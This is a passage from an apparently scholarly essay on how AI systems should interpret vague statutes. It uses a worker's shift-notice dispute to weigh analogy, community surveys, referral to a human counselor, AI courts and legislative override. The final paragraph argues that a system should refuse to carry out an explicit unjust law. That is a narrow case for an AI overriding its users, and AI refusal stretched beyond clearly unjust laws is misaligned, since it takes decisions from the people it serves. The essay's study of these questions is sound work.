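Sunstein concedes much of this, agreeing that everything resembles everything else in infinitely many ways, so analogy needs criteria that it can't supply. But he thinks general principles constrain judges even less. His example is *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which the Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilize people against their will. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes used an analogy in his opinion, but on Sunstein's account he was relying on a very general idea of public welfare, which he never tested against the narrower principles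 in other cases. Sunstein also thinks people's convictions about particular cases deserve more trust than their theories.

In the review, he also argues that judges who know their moral judgment is unreliable have a moral reason to adopt a method that relies on it less. He lists decisions that he expects Dworkin would also reject, including those that struck down laws on maximum hours and minimum wages, and objects that Dworkin never adequately addresses the risk of such mistakes. He accepts that analogies need principles to guide them, but replies that some principles are more controversial than others.

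Both points seem right, and Sunstein's is more useful for designing an AI system. People with very different politics could accept the moral principle that an employer with no emergency should leave workers time to arrange care. Far fewer would accept that a worker's family always comes before her employer's needs, and the system can decide Dana's case without that principle. The argument from fallibility is at least as strong for a model as for a judge, since there is no agreed test of a model's moral judgment. Narrow analogy fails when no decided case is close, and then the system has to use a broader principle or report that it has no answer.

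Researchers have already built something like this for AI alignment, called case-based reasoning. Experts start with a few cases and choose features that might matter, such as the age of someone using an online service. A language model generates variations on each case, people say what should happen in each, and another model learns from their answers. Abiri reports that Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang have shown that grounding decisions in past cases can make them more consistent, even when the underlying principles are abstract or contested.

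Caputo objects that the experts settle too much in advance. If they vary only the length of notice, and never whether the worker has somebody to look after, the system can't learn that Dana's father matters. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* therefore suggests that members of the public supply the cases' meaning. A participant picks a principle, such as "schedules should be fair". A model then generates situations in which the principle might apply, and the participant marks the ones that match what they meant. Researchers look for situations that participants with different principles decided the same way, and these become the fixed points for later analogies. Caputo calls the approach positivist because it draws on Hart and Sunstein, who both think a rule gets much of its meaning from how people have applied it.

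This was only a proposal, and Caputo acknowledges its gaps. A model asked for sample cases will probably produce typical ones, but the system most needs guidance on unusual ones. Somebody would also have to decide how much weight to give one recorded decision against another.

### Estimating what the community believes

Waluchow wanted judges to apply the community's considered commitments instead of their own views, and an AI could try to do the same. Given either the whole body of law or a record of public deliberations, it would predict how the community would judge Dana's case. If the prediction was accurate, the moral judgment would be the community's.

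Anthropic has tried part of this in its Collective Constitutional AI project. The project's reliance on the majority would also cause problems in interpreting statutes, which it didn't ask anyone to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 residents consider whether three days' notice is enough, and 100 of them look after a relative. Only 10 of these caregivers say it is enough, but 765 of the other 900 residents do. That makes 775 out of 1,000, so a system that followed the majority would move Dana's shift. Most of the people who outvoted the caregivers had little to lose, and this is the kind of vote that worried Waldron most.

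Estimating the community's commitments from its laws might protect caregivers better if other statutes give them leave from work or help with costs. But legislatures can neglect a small group for the same reason that a survey does, and then the system will find little in the law about that group.

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo proposes ranking the principles. Dworkin thought that political decisions should mainly respect majority opinion, but that this requirement relaxes or disappears when serious constitutional rights are in question. Caputo wants models to have similar "meta-principles" for deciding when to protect a minority from the majority's preference. It is unclear how to train this into a model. Developers could add the higher principles to the list and mark them as special, but Caputo says researchers would need to test whether a model actually considers them first. Someone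 also has to decide which cases involve a basic right. A caregiver may regard a week's notice as essential to her father's dignity, while her manager regards it as a matter of convenience, and the ranking can't decide the case until someone resolves that dispute. A ranking will limit the model's discretion much more if the protected rights are specific.

Deliberating about sample cases may help caregivers more. Suppose the organizers put Dana's situation to all 1,000 residents. Most might agree that a store should give a week's notice to a worker who has told it in advance that she looks after someone, some because they think of Dana's father and others because they think a competent manager can plan a week ahead. Caputo suggests a version of this in which participants choose principles on a platform like the one Anthropic used, then decide cases generated from those principles. He thinks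 the engineering would be manageable. But caregivers benefit only if someone includes a case like Dana's, and the 1,000 residents can't bind the state's other employers and workers unless the legislature gives them that authority.

### Asking a person

A system that can't settle a question could refer it to someone who can. Boeglin reproduces a procedure that Cullen O'Keefe, one of the authors of *Law-Following AI*, sketched in 2022:

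1. If an action is clearly illegal, the system doesn't take it.
2. If the action may be illegal, the system gives a legal counselor all the relevant information in an unbiased way and asks what legal consequences to expect. It weighs those consequences against the benefit to the person it serves, and then decides.
3. Otherwise, it goes ahead.

Suppose moving Dana's shift would save the store $200, and the fine for a violation is $1,000. If the counselor estimates a 30% chance that the change is illegal, the expected cost is $300 and the system leaves the shift alone. If the chance is 10%, the expected cost is $100 and the system moves it. O'Keefe wanted the system to weigh legal risks heavily and to assume a fair tribunal that knows all the facts, so that it gains nothing by hiding what it does. But Dana's interests still count in this calculation only through the size of the fine. If the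 legislature set a low fine, the system would treat possible violations as a business expense. Designers could avoid this by having the system follow the counselor's view of what the law requires, without weighing it against the store's savings.

The choice of counselor matters just as much. O'Keefe's counselor could be a human or an AI, and an AI counselor would need moral views too, perhaps from the same company's training. The store's lawyer works for the store, so a public agency would be a better choice for questions that affect outsiders. Tax authorities already do this when they give some taxpayers advance rulings. An official would then supply the moral judgment, and the agency could publish its answers for other employers.

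The time this takes officials may be less of an obstacle than it seems. If 1% of 10,000 decisions a year are doubtful, as in the letting-agent example, and each takes an official 15 minutes, the total is 25 hours a year. A worse problem is that the system refers only the questions it recognizes as doubtful. If it has learned from its training that three days is obviously fair, it won't refer that question to an official.

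Asking for clarification has a long history in law. Boeglin notes that when a human agent should see that an instruction has conflicting interpretations, the agent ordinarily has no authority to act until the principal clarifies it. OpenAI adopted a similar practice in 2025, when ChatGPT's agent asked users for permission before taking consequential actions. Boeglin thinks the practice was wise at an early stage but won't work for long, because there isn't always time to ask and an assistant that keeps asking isn't much use.

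Boeglin also considers what a system should do when the law doesn't settle a question and it has to make an ethical choice. It could look to the law for guidance beyond its strict requirements. For instance, a criminal statute that protects everyone under eighteen needs an exact cutoff for courts to apply, but a system might infer that it is also wrong to do the same thing to someone who turned eighteen yesterday. Boeglin suggests that a system might even try to be something like Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, which would give it more moral discretion. Alternatively, it could switch to an ethical theory such as utilitarianism. This would make its reasoning more predictable, but somebody would have to choose the theory, and no theory is universally accepted.

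The last option is to defer to the person the system works for, which suits choices that mostly affect that person. In Dana's case, as in Rosa's, this would favor the side that already has the system's help. The system could ask Dana instead. If she says Saturday is fine, nobody has to work out what "reasonable notice" means, though some workers will find it hard to refuse their employer.

### Public control of the interpreter

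Abiri would give the public control over both an AI system's principles and their interpretation. Citizens would create an AI constitution, and developers would have to train every powerful model used in the country on it, whether the government or a company ran the model. Officials would first educate the public about AI, and anyone could then suggest ideas at hearings or online. A small group of experts, policymakers and representatives of interested groups would draft the text, mostly in private so they could bargain. The public would then debate the draft and approve it, perhaps in a referendum.

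A publicly written constitution would still contain vague words, so Abiri also proposes AI courts. Dana could sue, arguing that the scheduling system had treated her unfairly under the constitution. The court would decide her case and add its ruling to a public collection, which developers would use to train later models. A model could cite the rulings it relied on, and people could argue that it had picked the wrong ones. Independent auditors would test how the models behave. The state might fine developers who didn't comply, or shield compliant developers from liability.

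The judges of an AI court would have to make moral judgments about fairness, and Waldron's questions about why they should decide would also apply to them. But they would at least hold a public office and hear from both Dana and the store, which is a considerable improvement on a company's training process. Abiri expects rulings to affect mainly new models, because constantly retraining models already in use isn't practical. This limit may matter less for a system that can look up new rulings as it works.

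The scheme, which Abiri calls a thought experiment, assumes that training a model on a constitution works as developers say it does. In the United States, a court might decide that forcing companies to train models on set principles is compelled speech, like the compulsory flag salute that the Supreme Court struck down in 1943. But Abiri thinks one could defend the scheme as a way to improve public debate, which some scholars consider the purpose of free speech. Smaller countries might struggle to make foreign developers comply.

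Legislatures can override an AI's reading of a statute without any new institution, as they have long done with courts. If legislators think three days is too short, they can amend the statute to say seven, and a system that follows the law will have to use seven. But courts publish their rulings, whereas a scheduling system may treat three days as reasonable without this being disclosed. Each worker might think her own manager had decided. Legislators can't reverse a reading they have never heard of, so they would need to require companies to publish how their systems read unsettled provisions and roughly how many people each reading affects.

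With that information, override could work better against an AI system than against human managers. Five hundred managers might have dozens of ideas about reasonable notice, and legislators could address them all in one vote only by replacing the word. If one model applies the same reading in every store, legislators have a definite rule to accept or reject. They may still do neither, as Canada's experience with its rights charter suggests. To address this, an AI's reading could lapse after two years unless an agency or the legislature confirmed it. The system would then return to a default the legislature had chosen, such as leaving the shift unchanged unless the worker agrees.

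### The cost of keeping close to past law

A designer might keep Dworkin's theory but reduce morality's role in it. In *Law as Weak Integrity*, Hiebaum argues for such a theory, combining Dworkin's ideas with positivism and with legal realism, a school that studies what judges actually do and doubts that rules explain all of it. Hiebaum thinks Dworkin got some fundamental things right but gave morality too prominent a role in interpretation. Hiebaum also thinks Dworkin should have accepted that difficult questions in civil and constitutional law may have far fewer uniquely correct answers than he supposed.

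If Hiebaum is right, there may be no correct answer about Dana's three days. A system that told the manager "the law forbids this" would then overstate the law. It should report that the law leaves the question open, and say whose rule it is using to fill the gap. That is more honest than claiming to have found the answer, but designers still have to choose which rule to use. If morality gets a smaller role, past decisions are likely to get a larger one, which is dangerous when those decisions are unjust.

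In 1984 Raymond Wacks, a South African law professor who accepted Dworkin's theory, called on the country's liberal judges to resign. As Dyzenhaus explains in *Dworkin and Unjust Law*, so much of South African law served apartheid by then that Wacks thought the best theory of it was white supremacy. A judge who followed Dworkin's method would therefore have a legal duty to decide hard cases on white supremacist grounds. The philosopher Joseph Raz used the same example to object that Dworkin's theory seemed to require a South African judge to extend apartheid.

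The method Wacks and Raz discussed leaves the judge some room for moral judgment. Methods that leave less room do worse with unjust laws. A text-first system would apply racial laws as written. A system that estimated the community's morality from its statutes would find white supremacy in them, and a survey limited to voters would leave out most of the population. Narrow analogy could even spread the injustice to other areas of law. Dworkin imagined a Nazi statute that gave only "Aryans" remedies in contract disputes with Jews. An "Aryan" then argues that accident law should, by analogy, hold Jews liable even when they weren't at fault. A system that looked only for the closest precedent might accept this argument. Dworkin thought a judge could and should reject it.

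Dworkin answered this criticism in several ways. At first he accepted that legal and moral rights could conflict, and said the judge might then have to lie about the law, resign, or stay and appeal to morality. Hart replied that this left Dworkin's theory no different from positivism. Dworkin later separated what the law is from whether a court should enforce it, as he did with the Fugitive Slave Act. He also suggested that some principles are too repugnant to justify anything, even if they explain many decisions, so the requirement of justification would exclude them.

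Dyzenhaus, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Dworkin, thinks the idea of screening is promising but needs more support, because it seems a wicked legislature could remove the better principles by statute. He finds that support in the work of the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who held that rulers who govern through law must meet certain standards. For example, their rules must be general, public and clear, and officials must follow them. Drawing on studies of apartheid and other legal systems, Dyzenhaus argues that legislators who want to deny a group its standing have to say so explicitly or give officials powers that no court can review. If they aren't fully explicit, judges can read the law as treating everyone it governs as a responsible person.

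Human rights lawyers in South Africa argued this way, using the parts of the law that recognized their clients as full legal persons to challenge the parts that didn't, and they named Dworkin as an inspiration. The same theory that seemed to require judges to extend apartheid therefore also helped lawyers resist it. Its effect depends largely on how free the interpreter is to treat an unjust line of decisions as a mistake. A designer who requires an AI's readings to fit past decisions very closely takes that freedom away.

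The danger also exists in democracies. The case that opened Canada's Senate to women depended on whether the word "persons" included them. A system that relied heavily on how officials had previously used the word would probably have kept women out.

The South African lawyers' approach suggests a limited kind of moral judgment that designers could allow. The system would choose the reading that treats people as equals unless the legislature had clearly said otherwise. This rule resembles New Zealand's instruction to its courts, and a legislature could publicly adopt it for AI systems. The rule would be a moral one, but it wouldn't let the system rank every reading by its own values. Applying it would still take some judgment, because people disagree about what equal treatment requires. In Dana's case, the system might choose a reading that counts the time she needs to arrange care, so that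 caregivers can keep their jobs on the same terms as others.

No presumption can help when an unjust statute is explicit. Dyzenhaus thinks a judge in that position can stay in office, apply the statute, and protest on legal as well as moral grounds. He compares this to the British courts' declarations that a statute is incompatible with human rights. An AI system could likewise tell its user what the statute says and report the conflict to a public agency. In apartheid South Africa, however, the report would have gone to a government that black citizens could not vote out, so the system should also have refused to help carry out the law.
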